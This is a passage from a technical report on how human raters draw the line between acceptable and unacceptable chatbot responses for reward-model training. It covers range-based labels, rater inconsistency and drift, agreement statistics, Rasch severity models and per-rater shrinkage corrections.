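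The psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland developed a related idea, the latitude of acceptance, around 1960. Sherif, Kelly and colleagues define it in *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action* as the position a person finds most acceptable plus all the others the person accepts. The latitude of rejection contains the positions the person finds objectionable. A latitude of noncommitment may lie between them, containing the positions the person neither accepts nor rejects.

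One of their studies shows why the middle category matters. Indian students in the United States sorted 50 statements about India into as many categories as they liked, then marked which categories were acceptable and which were objectionable. Ten were committed nationalists and ten took no part in Indian affairs, but both groups felt favourably about their country.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Neither |
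|---|---|---|---|
| Committed nationalists | 16.0 | 30.3 | 3.7 |
| Less involved students | 21.9 | 14.9 | 13.2 |

The groups differed significantly in how many statements they rejected and how many they left open, but not in how many they accepted. With an accept-or-reject label, the less involved students would have had to choose one or the other for those 13 statements, and the developer would have mistaken their indifference for acceptance or rejection. The groups were small, but the pattern suggests that a rater can have two boundaries, one where acceptance stops and another where rejection starts.

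These latitudes are counts of statements rather than ranges on a scale. *Latitude of Acceptance and the Semantic Differential* examines Diab's proposal to record them directly on rating scales and score each person by the average of their latitude. The average would be easy to analyse, but it discards the latitude's width, which was the reason to ask for a range.

### Minimum and preferred levels

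A single range treats every value inside it as equally good. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) instead ask for two limits on each property: a hard bound that the result must not cross, and a soft bound that the user would like it to reach. In their main example, radiotherapy for cervical cancer, a doctor might want the radiation to cover over 95% of the tumour and refuse any plan below 90%. For the bladder, the doctor might prefer a dose below 513 centigrays and refuse anything above 601.

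In the painkiller example, the hard bound would be 0, which falls between B and C. The soft bound might be 1.5, the score of response A, which also suggests asking a pharmacist. With both numbers, a developer can distinguish a response to block from one that only needs improving.

In each round, the system shows the user a few options, and the user moves one bound. The system treats the new position as a noisy reading of the bound the user has in mind. It also assumes that the user cares most about the options closest to the moved bound, and ranks the options by how close they are to it. It then updates its estimate of the user's preferences and chooses the next options.

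Chen and colleagues tested this with 21 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who picked AI-generated photographs for magazine covers. Each photograph involved a trade-off between realism and vivid colour, and the instructions described the balance to aim for. Every worker used four formats: bounds, pairwise comparisons, a ranking of all the options shown and a ranking of some of them.

| Average rating from 1 to 5 | Bounds | Comparisons | Full ranking | Partial ranking |
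|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to express preferences | 4.25 | 3.20 | 2.58 | 3.58 |
| Mental effort | 3.75 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 3.00 |

By the second round, workers had seen better options when they set bounds than when they used comparisons or full rankings. The advantage over partial rankings was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Workers also trusted the bounds system more than any of the others. However, they found it harder work, and Chen and colleagues suggest this was partly because workers had to choose exact numbers on sliders.

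The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format. The bounds system also searched for good options just outside the user's limits and showed them, so that users could be confident they weren't missing anything. In a separate test, this search improved a measure of how soon users stopped after seeing a good option, from 0.62 to 0.80. The systems also used different methods to choose which options to show. The measure of success was a formula built from soft and hard bounds, which may have favoured the system that asked for them.

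Their second test used three real patients' records and six competing goals. A domain expert had 30 minutes to find a treatment plan as good as the doctor-approved one, which scored 1. The expert averaged 1.11 with bounds and about 0.8 with each of the other formats. For one patient, the best plan found through comparisons covered only 89.0% of the tumour, below the 90% minimum that the researchers gave as an example of a hard bound. But the test had only three cases and one expert, and the extra search may again have helped.

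Neither this study nor those by Ellerby and colleagues and Lee and colleagues trained a language model's reward model on ranges given by people, so the evidence for doing so is indirect. People can use ranges sensibly, and setting bounds may help them find an option they want, but it is still unclear whether these labels would produce a better reward model than verdicts collected for the same amount of money.

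### Combining five raters' ranges

Suppose five raters each mark the range of bluntness they would accept in a reply to someone who asks for feedback on a poem. Their ranges are 20 to 60, 30 to 70, 40 to 80, 10 to 50 and 35 to 90. To combine them, the developer counts how many ranges include each level.

| Bluntness | Raters who accept it |
|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 1 |
| 20 to 30 | 2 |
| 30 to 35 | 3 |
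| 35 to 40 | 4 |
| 40 to 50 | 5 |
| 50 to 60 | 4 |
| 60 to 70 | 3 |
| 70 to 80 | 2 |
| 80 to 90 | 1 |

A majority of the raters accepts a bluntness of 30 to 70, and all five accept 40 to 50. A developer who wants at least four of the five to agree would use 35 to 60. Ellerby and colleagues draw their results in the same way, as a curve that is highest where the most ranges overlap. The counts can also be training targets. A reply with a bluntness of 65 would have a target of 0.6, because three of the five raters accept it.

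Five accept-or-reject labels on a reply with a bluntness of 65 would give the same 0.6 for that reply, but no information about the rest of the scale. To find both ends of the majority range from such labels, the developer would need to collect them for replies at many levels of bluntness.

Taking the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends can give a range that most raters reject. Here it also gives 30 to 70, but only because all five ranges overlap. Suppose instead that two raters accept 10 to 30, two accept 70 to 90 and one accepts 40 to 60. The medians give 40 to 60, which four of the five raters reject. Counting the raters who accept each level shows that no level has a majority.

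### What a range costs

Setting two limits requires two decisions, and the workers in Chen and colleagues' study noticed the effort. Participants in Ellerby and colleagues' experiment answered 63 questions in 30 to 40 minutes, or about half a minute each. Jackson's respondents took about an hour to rate six acts in each of 42 situations, or less than a minute and a half per approval curve. Rating several examples may therefore be a reasonable way to find a range without asking for one, especially if raters find it hard to think in numbers.

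Applying a limit on bluntness also requires somebody to measure how blunt each reply is, on the same scale that the raters used. If those measurements are typically off by 10 points, a reply measured at 65 could easily be above the upper limit of 70.

Raters may also interpret the numbers differently. LaFave and Sherif, in *Reference scale and placement of items with the own categories procedure*, recount experiments in which people with opposing views on a social issue placed the same statements differently on a scale, particularly the supposedly neutral ones. Two raters might both set their limit at 70 but disagree about which replies exceed it. Sample replies at 20, 40, 60 and 80 would give raters a common reference.

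A single rater's endpoint can also be ambiguous. An upper end of 70 could be the last level the rater would accept without hesitation or the first they would refuse. Asking separately for hard and soft bounds removes some of this ambiguity, as does asking a plain question such as "What is the bluntest reply you would still accept?"

Separate ranges also can't capture interactions between properties. Suppose raters accept bluntness up to 70 and replies as short as 20 words. A reply that is both very blunt and very short satisfies both limits, but may come across as contemptuous. The developer could ask about combinations, but their number grows quickly as properties are added. Chen and colleagues let users change only one bound at a time because they worried that the relationships between several goals would overwhelm people.

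### Conditions instead of numbers

A response is often unacceptable because of how it fits the prompt, rather than because it contains too much or too little of something. For example, the missing warning in response C matters much less if the user has said that they hardly drink. To capture this, a developer needs to know how the boundary b(x) depends on the prompt.

*NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu et al., 2023) collected this kind of information about everyday behaviour. For most datasets, raters read about a situation and judge whether an act is appropriate. NormBank's raters instead got a setting and a behaviour, and described the circumstances in which the behaviour would be "expected", "okay" or "unexpected". They chose roles, personal attributes, surroundings and other behaviours from menus, and joined them with "and" and "or". For example, spitting at the dentist's is unexpected if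 the person is the dentist or a patient who is checking in.

The dataset contains about 155,000 such norms, with an average of 2.6 conditions each. In one example, it's usually okay for a waiter to drink soda, and usually okay to drink soda while working, but not for a waiter to drink soda while working. A developer who recorded the two conditions separately would get the combined case wrong.

A language model trained on the data chose the right label out of three 75.4% of the time when tested on combinations of setting and behaviour that it hadn't seen. This suggests that a reward model could learn from conditions as well, though the researchers didn't try to score a chatbot's responses.

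People find conditions hard to write. Raters had to pass a test and then a trial round, in which the researchers wrote 75 to 200 words of feedback on each of 2,502 submissions. Yet when other people checked a sample of the finished data, a majority judged only 55% of the situations correct. Some of the disagreement reflects different experience rather than mistakes. For example, a rater who seemed to know Cambodian customs marked honouring one's ancestors at Cambodian New Year as normal, while a rater who didn't know them marked it as unexpected. Conditions written by GPT-3, an older language model, did slightly better at 61%, perhaps because they were more conventional and so drew fewer objections.

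Ziems and colleagues acknowledge that some situations can't reasonably be reduced to a list of conditions. They also designed the labels to describe how people behave, not to give moral advice. This limits the labels' use as boundary judgements, because "unexpected" covers both forbidden acts and very rare ones. Bringing a harp to a café is unexpected, but no one would need to stop it. A developer who borrowed the method for a chatbot should ask when a response would be unacceptable rather than unexpected, because an unusual answer about painkillers may still be safe.

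## Would the same rater draw the boundary in the same place again?

Suppose 62% of raters accept response B, the one-line warning about painkillers and alcohol. Every rater might waver, accepting B 62% of the time, or 62% of the raters might always accept it while the rest always reject it. A developer with one label per rater can't tell which is true without asking the same people again.

If a wavering rater accepts a response with probability p each time, independently, two verdicts match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Using the ordered-category model for ratings, with the boundary at 0, this gives:

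| Response | Latent score | Chance of acceptance | Chance that two verdicts match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| D | −2.0 | 0.12 | 0.79 |

Raters who never waver would always give the same label when they judge a case again. Others are least consistent near the boundary, so a repeat test that uses only clear cases will overstate how consistent raters are on boundary cases.

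### Asking again after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested whether raters repeat their choices. Participants compared two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better".

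The second figure is close to 50%, but someone answering at random would have matched less often than that, because participants could also answer "about the same". Slight preferences can be expected to flip more easily, since the Bradley-Terry model predicts this for responses with similar scores. But there were so few comparisons that the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about 22 points and could be due to chance.

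The researchers then trained and tested their reward model only on the strong preferences. That is reasonable for predicting which answer people like, but if the labels were verdicts, it would discard the most borderline cases, as dropping the "unsure" ratings probably did for Sparrow.

Repeated comparisons also can't show whether a rater's boundary has moved, because the rater's severity cancels out when two items are compared. To check the boundary, a developer has to ask the same rater to repeat verdicts or ratings.

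### Identical replies, different scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the labels used in RLHF don't record real preferences. For evidence, they searched two existing datasets for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, the dataset with the question about South Africa's president, people scored chatbot replies in their own conversations. In the other, *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for advice on trafficking children marked the top.

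To find similar prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model that turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They counted two prompts as similar if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. The PluriHarms cutoff is lower because none of its raters scored the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the same person's two scores differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of the differences.

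| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Average difference over all pairs | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

These rates overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies. In most of the other 71, the person had scored two different replies to the same prompt, so giving them different scores was not a contradiction.

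The PRISM rate is also uncertain. The 19.9% figure fits with an average difference of 23.7 points only if the inconsistent pairs differ by nearly 60 points on average. In a robustness check in the same paper, with the same 0.9 cutoff, 54.9% of 43,933 similar pairs are counted as inconsistent. This larger set probably contains many more pairs with different replies, so its rate isn't a better estimate of how often people change their minds.

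The cleanest evidence is a set of 44 pairs in which the prompt, reply and language model were identical but the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. But the researchers found these pairs by searching only among pairs that differed by at least 15 points, so we can't tell from them how often people gave an identical reply the same score. The researchers also ignored the earlier conversation when matching pairs. Someone who gave the same "You're welcome!" 100 points once and 50 another time may have been scoring the advice that came before it.

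### Answering without an opinion

Ghafouri and colleagues explain most of the 44 cases with two ideas from research on surveys and decisions. The first is the non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents apparently had no stable view and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

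The second is the constructed preference, a judgement formed on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A classic example is preference reversal, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. A rater might accept response B while thinking of a user in a hurry, then reject it a week later while thinking of a relative who drinks too much. Unlike a non-attitude, both verdicts reflect something the rater cares about.

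Collecting more verdicts from raters who have no view about the dose of an obscure drug only measures their clicking habits more precisely. But if raters are weighing brevity against safety, repeated verdicts show how often they favor each, at least when the question is asked that way. The developer could then decide which should take priority and say so in the instructions.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Four more looked like mistakes. In one of these, someone gave 47 points and then 1 to a chatbot that had only repeated the user's sentence. They judged the last case to be a real but unsettled opinion about whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement.

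The 57% share of non-attitudes is weak evidence about boundary judgements. The researchers classified cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. Of the 44 cases, 18 were greetings, thanks and the like, and all 18 were classed as non-attitudes, which follows closely from that criterion. The researchers acknowledge that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores. Only four cases involved contested values, and a person with no settled view of "Hi there!" may still have a firm one about whether a chatbot should call alcohol harmless.

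The examples do support some of their practical advice. They suggest a plain acceptable-or-unacceptable choice for generic content, since a 100-point scale would have little to measure. They also recommend an "unsure" option, so that raters without an opinion can say so.

### The same request in other words

The PluriHarms figures are even harder to interpret because the 673 pairs of scores came from only seven pairs of prompts, and Li and colleagues expected different ratings in four of those. In one of the four, the first prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, and the second asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. The researchers had generated 11 versions of each starting prompt with graded levels of harm and kept at most two, so similar prompts could differ in harm by design. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs of scores, a rater gave a clearly higher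 score to the prompt that the researchers considered more harmful.

The other three pairs are a better test of rewording, because the researchers judged both prompts in each pair to be equivalent.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm, first version | Average harm, second version | Raters who moved by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
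| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Overall, 16.7% of the scores moved by more than 30 points and another 12.5% by 16 to 30. The Goldman Sachs pair lowers the 16.7% figure because almost everyone found both prompts harmless. For the other two pairs, 23% of scores moved by more than 30 points.

The app and reactor prompts show two different problems. Many people changed their scores a lot between the two app prompts, but the changes went in both directions and the averages stayed within about a point of each other. A developer could deal with this by asking more people. For the reactor, rewording lowered the average by 15 points, and asking more people would only confirm that gap. A developer who blocked prompts with an average harm score above 70 would block the first reactor prompt and allow the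 second.

One rater gave 100 to a reactor prompt that asked for steps to override the controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to one that asked for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Someone who knows little about reactors might take the second for ordinary engineering. The prompts also arguably differ in substance, and a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

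That human check was necessary because embeddings are only a rough guide to whether two texts mean the same thing. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found a correlation of 0.417 between embedding similarity and people's judgements of similarity in meaning. They tested chatbot responses with a different embedding model, so the correlation for these prompts could be higher or lower.

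Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey in which 15 people rated two pairs of reworded prompts. The average scores shifted by 17.7 points per pair, but only two participants (about 13%) changed their ratings by 15 points or more. Those two would have had to change their ratings by far more than 15 points to produce such a shift, so the survey adds little to the larger dataset.

### Do inconsistent raters accept more?

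The paper claims that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If the inconsistent raters were also systematically lenient, they would shift the boundary in one direction, and adding more of them wouldn't correct the shift.

This claim uses a new measure of inconsistency, unrelated to the pairs of similar prompts. Language models first sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater and theme, the researchers then calculated

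inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the rater's scores.

A variance ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores are as spread out within the theme as across unrelated prompts. Raters with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others did, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65.

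A low ratio shows that a rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. It doesn't show that the rater would repeat a judgement, because nobody rated anything twice. In one prompt about self-harm, the user asked which household items are dangerous in order to avoid them. A rater who scores this prompt low and a request for self-harm instructions high will have a larger ratio than a rater who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm. The more careful rater may therefore count as inconsistent.

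The scale's upper limit may also explain part of the correlation, because strict raters have less room to vary near it. In an invented example, a lenient rater scores five prompts about weapons 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and five about privacy 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A stricter rater scores every prompt 30 points higher, up to the maximum of 100, and so gives four of the weapons prompts 100. Both raters rank harms in the same way, but the inconsistency ratio for weapons is 0.20 for the lenient rater and 0.03 for the strict one.

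Dividing by the rater's overall variance partly corrects for this. In the example it reverses the result for privacy, where the strict rater's ratio is 0.33 and the lenient rater's is still 0.20. The ceiling's contribution to the −0.65 therefore depends on how many themes consist mostly of very harmful prompts.

The 18.6% figure is doubtful too. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. On 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), panels drawn only from the more consistent half of raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters. Panels drawn only from the less consistent half differed on 11 prompts. Neither count gives 18.6%, but their sum is 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Removing inconsistent raters therefore seems to change 11.3% of verdicts, and even that requires removing half of all raters. Using a random half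 would probably have changed some verdicts as well, since the verdict on a prompt with scores around 50 can change with the panel, but the reported counts don't include that comparison.

So a developer who filtered raters by this ratio would get a stricter boundary but wouldn't know whether it was more dependable. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would improve a reward model.

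### When bad cases become rare

A rater's boundary can also move because the other cases change. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked 84 Harvard students to act as members of an ethics board and each approve or reject 240 short proposals for experiments on people. The researchers used earlier ratings from other people to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it was an itching remedy and record how they reacted when it made them itch.

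Levari and colleagues showed half of the students a steady mix in which a third of the proposals were unethical. For the other half, the unethical share started at a third and fell in steps to about 4%. The researchers compared each group's first 48 decisions with its last 48. Students who saw the steady mix rejected ambiguous proposals about as often at the end as at the start, while students who saw fewer and fewer unethical proposals rejected ambiguous ones more often at the end.

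The researchers found the same pattern with colours and faces. When blue dots became rare, people started calling purple dots blue, and when threatening faces became rare, they started seeing neutral faces as threatening. With the dots, the effect persisted when the researchers warned people that blue would become rarer, and when they told people to be consistent and paid them for it. The effect reversed when blue dots became more common. The researchers didn't try warnings or payment with the ethics proposals, so people might resist the effect better when they have reasons to refer to.

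These students applied a different boundary at the end of the session than at the start. That is a problem for a reward model, which needs one boundary for each prompt, even if the students did nothing wrong. There is no correct verdict on the itching plant, and an ethics board with few serious cases might sensibly look harder at the minor ones.

Some professions have the opposite problem. In a simulated baggage-screening test, people missed many more guns and knives when the share of bags containing them fell from 50% to 2%. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested whether feedback explains the difference. They cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% and had each person do the task twice, once with feedback after every answer and once without. As blue became rare, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue when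 they had no feedback, and fewer when they had it.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms and become more reluctant to say "blue". A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had started with feedback didn't broaden the category after the feedback stopped. This suggests that the reluctance can outlast the feedback.

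### Raters of an improving chatbot

Training is supposed to make bad responses rarer, so raters who work on successive versions of a chatbot are in a similar position to the second group of students. Going by the experiments, they will start to reject milder faults if they receive no feedback. An invented example shows the consequences for a rater who judges 100 responses from an early version and 100 from a later one.

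| | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| A, full explanation | 25 | 60 |
| B, one-line warning | 25 | 30 |
| C, missing warning | 25 | 8 |
| D, calls alcohol harmless | 25 | 2 |
| Rejected if the boundary stays at 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Rejected if the boundary has risen to 1 | – | 40 |

By the original standard, the share of unacceptable responses has fallen from 50% to 10%. But if the rater's boundary has risen above B, the developer sees a fall to only 40% and concludes that training has barely worked.

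The inconsistent labels also affect the reward model. Across the two batches, the rater accepted B 25 times and rejected it 30 times. A reward model that takes only the prompt and the response as input can't distinguish early labels from late ones, so it learns that B is slightly more likely to be unacceptable than acceptable. Further training would then steer the chatbot away from short, correct warnings that the rater used to accept.

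Regular feedback could cause the opposite error. If a developer checks raters against expert verdicts and tells them about every mistake, they may become reluctant to reject anything and let the few remaining Cs and Ds through. Feedback also requires a correct answer. Lyu and colleagues got theirs by dividing their range of colours in half, but a developer needs someone with the authority to decide whether B is acceptable.

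Either error affects verdicts and ratings. Comparisons escape it as long as the shift applies equally to both responses.

Applying these results to chatbot ratings is an extrapolation. The students had a single session and no detailed standard, while professional raters may work for months on many subjects, following written guidelines. Guidelines that explicitly settle borderline cases might prevent much of the drift, but months of work might also give the boundary more time to move.

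A rater's standards might also change for reasons unrelated to the responses. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that long periods of stressful work could alter what raters reward. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data. It notes that if many raters work under the same conditions and shift in the same direction, averaging their labels won't remove the error.

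### Telling drift from wavering

Developers can measure both by showing raters some earlier responses again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend making 5 to 8% of each rater's items repeats, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per rater enough for a reliable estimate of consistency, which seems optimistic. If a rater gives the same verdict 80% of the time, an estimate from 20 repeats has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. That may be enough to notice someone who clicks at random, but not to tell a good rater from a slightly better one.

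The repeat rate alone also doesn't show whether a rater is wavering or drifting. Suppose two raters each judge 40 borderline responses, accept 24 of them and judge the same 40 again some months later.

| | Wavering rater | Drifting rater |
|---|---|---|
| Changed from accept to reject | 8 | 14 |
| Changed from reject to accept | 8 | 2 |
| Accepted the second time | 24 | 12 |

Each rater repeated 60% of their verdicts. The first rater's changes cancel out, but the second rater now accepts half as many responses, having changed 14 verdicts from accept to reject and only 2 the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time. The developer can offset the first rater's inconsistency by collecting more labels, but more labels from the second rater would only locate the new boundary more precisely.

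To prevent drift, a developer could keep the mix of cases steady by adding poor responses from earlier versions to every batch. This may work, since the students who saw a steady mix kept their standard. But the developer would be paying raters to judge responses whose faults it already knows. Adding too many could also make raters less willing to call a response poor, just as people became less willing to call a dot blue when blue dots became more common.

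## When raters draw the boundary in different places, what do their labels measure?

Raters whose standards never drift can still disagree. Suppose one accepts response B, the one-line warning about painkillers and alcohol, and another rejects it. Their labels don't show why they disagree, but the remedy depends on the cause.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance error | A rater who usually accepts B misreads it | More labels |
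| Severity | One rater is stricter about every response | Estimate the strictness and allow for it |
| Different readings of the criterion | One takes "acceptable" to mean "true", the other "complete" | Clearer instructions |
| Different standards | Both understand the question but tolerate different amounts of risk | A decision about whose standard applies |

Raters usually disagree about the boundary for several reasons at once, and a developer who picks the wrong remedy can make the problem worse. Collecting more labels won't help if half of the raters are answering a different question.

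### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of responses that two raters label the same way. When violations are rare, this share can be high even if the raters disagree about most of the responses that either one rejects. Suppose two raters judge 1,000 responses and each rejects 20, but they have only 5 rejections in common. They both accept 965 responses and both reject 5, so they agree on 97%. Yet each rater accepts 15 of the 20 responses that the other rejects.

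Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. If each rater rejected a random 2% of responses, they would agree 0.98² + 0.02² = 96.1% of the time. The observed agreement of 97% is barely higher, so kappa is only 0.23.

However, kappa also depends on how common violations are. Take two raters who each give the correct label 95% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 90.5% of responses however common violations are. If half of the responses are violations, their kappa is 0.81. If only 2% are violations, their kappa is 0.25, because most of their rejections are then mistakes. A low kappa for a chatbot that rarely commits violations therefore doesn't show that the raters have become careless. Reporting how often both raters reject the same response also helps.

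Krippendorff's alpha suits rating scales, because it can treat a 1 against a 5 as a bigger disagreement than a 4 against a 5. Its formula is

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same response, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0.

Alpha can also be negative, even when every rater is consistent. If one rater gives every response a 4 and another gives every response a 2, their ratings of the same response always differ, whereas two ratings drawn at random from all their ratings match half the time. Alpha is then about −1. These raters differ by a constant, without rating at random or ranking the responses in opposite orders.

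Correlation has the reverse weakness, because it ignores constant differences between raters. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' scores had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with human scores, so by this measure the models were about equally good. But the harshest and the most lenient model were 219 points apart on average, so the choice of model could decide whether a student near the pass mark passed.

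### Severity at work

A rater with severity s accepts a response with probability σ(r − b − s), where r is the response's latent score and b is the boundary. Here b is 0 and two raters have severities of 0 and 1.

| Response | Accepted by the lenient rater | Accepted by the strict rater |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The strict rater treats B exactly as the lenient rater treats C. A developer who looked only at agreement on B would hardly notice this difference in severity, because these two raters agree about B 47% of the time, compared with 53% for two raters who both had a severity of 0.

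Differences in severity between raters cause the most error when the raters judge different material. If the strict rater labels all the medical prompts and the lenient one labels all the wine prompts, a reward model will learn that medical answers must meet a higher standard. Medical answers may deserve a higher standard, but these labels would look the same even if they didn't.

Educational testing has dealt with harsh and lenient examiners for decades, often with a model that takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. For accept-or-reject labels it is the formula above, written as log-odds:

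log(P(accept) / P(reject)) = r − b − s

For B, the log-odds are 0.5 for the lenient rater and −0.5 for the strict one. For A, they are 1.5 and 0.5. The gap is 1 for every response, so a developer can estimate it from any responses the two raters have in common. A precise estimate takes many verdicts. With 100 from each rater on responses like B, the margin of error is still about 0.6. Raters who share no responses can be compared through a chain of other raters with overlapping responses, but without such a chain, the developer can't tell a strict rater from a bad batch of responses.

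The many-facet Rasch model extends this to rating scales and to several questions about the same item. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of summaries from 1 to 5:

log(P(c + 1) / P(c)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the rater's severity, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion being rated, such as fluency, and τ_c is the threshold between ratings c and c + 1. The thresholds correspond to the cut points in the ordered-category model, though this model compares only neighbouring ratings.

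Statisticians in the Rasch tradition require the data to fit the equation. If the gap between two raters changes from response to response, they look for a fault in the question or in a rater's behaviour rather than adding parameters until the model fits. This requirement is demanding. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that such models usually assume a rater is equally strict with every subject and doesn't change over a session. The students on the mock ethics board broke the second assumption when they rejected ambiguous proposals more often as unethical ones became rare.

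### Language models as strict raters

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used the many-facet model to compare AI raters with people. In an existing dataset, 11,143 people had rated 50,070 social media comments by answering ten questions, ranging from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Nine language models answered the same questions. The researchers fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulty at the values estimated from people's answers, and estimated only the models' severities and the thresholds between their ratings.

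All nine models flagged comments more readily than the median person. (The paper's scale measures hatefulness, so a rater with high "severity" is slow to call a comment hateful, the reverse of how this report uses the term.) Across a set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less readily, with a correlation of 0.52.

A single severity score per model didn't describe the differences well, though. In 30 of the 90 cases tested, a model was significantly stricter or more lenient on a particular question than its overall severity predicted. The models readily applied the general label "hate speech" but were less ready to agree that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. They seem to have read the extreme questions more literally than people did. Severity also depended on the comment's target. Every model flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected,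 and most flagged comments about gay people less readily.

The order of the questions also affected the ratings. Putting the genocide question first made four of the less capable models significantly less likely to flag. For one of them, the odds of moving up to the next rating fell by nearly half.

The study also shows that models can agree on their answers without using the five options as five ordered steps. On the question about violence, the models' alpha was 0.76, which is acceptable by a common guideline (0.67 or more). "Strongly agree" should take more evidence than "agree", but the estimated thresholds for this question were out of order.

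People rather than chatbots wrote the comments, most were in English, and each model answered only once per comment. Given the results, it still seems doubtful that a developer could make AI and human ratings comparable by subtracting one constant from each rater's scores.

### Pulling each rater towards the average

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, proposes a correction meant for reward models. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, and it assumes that a rater's score for a response follows a straight line:

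rating = slope × reward model's score + offset + error

The offset is how high the rater scores in general, so a high offset on a quality scale means leniency. The slope is how much the rater's scores change when the reward model's score changes. A rater who uses only the range from 60 to 80 has a small slope.

1. The developer trains one reward model on everybody's labels.
2. For each rater, the method fits a line from the reward model's scores to that rater's ratings.
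3. It pulls each slope and offset towards the average rater's.

The last step is needed because some raters have given very few ratings, and a few unusual responses can make a typical rater look extreme. The corrected value is

ω × rater's own estimate + (1 − ω) × average, where ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

Here τ² is the variance of raters' true offsets, and V is the uncertainty in the estimate of this rater's offset. Suppose a rater's estimated offset is 12 points, the average is 0, τ² is 100 and V is 50. Then ω is 100/150, or two-thirds, and the corrected offset is 8. If the rater had given four times as many ratings, V would be about 12.5 and the corrected offset 10.7, because the method pulls an estimate less toward the average when it is based on more ratings.

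Raj tested PEBS on scores from 1,394 PRISM participants. With a single line fitted to everyone, predictions of a person's held-out scores were typically off by 25.5 points out of 100. Fitting each person separately reduced this error to 23.7 points, and PEBS reduced it to 23.3, an improvement of 8.58% over the single line. On the PluriHarms harm ratings, the improvement was 9.66%.

On PRISM, correcting only the offsets cut the error by 7.46%, and correcting only the slopes cut it by 0.74%. Correcting the offsets helped even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores to remove their information, because someone who has mostly given 80s will probably give another. So people differ in severity, but this explains only a modest part of how their scores vary, and an error of 23 points remains after the correction.

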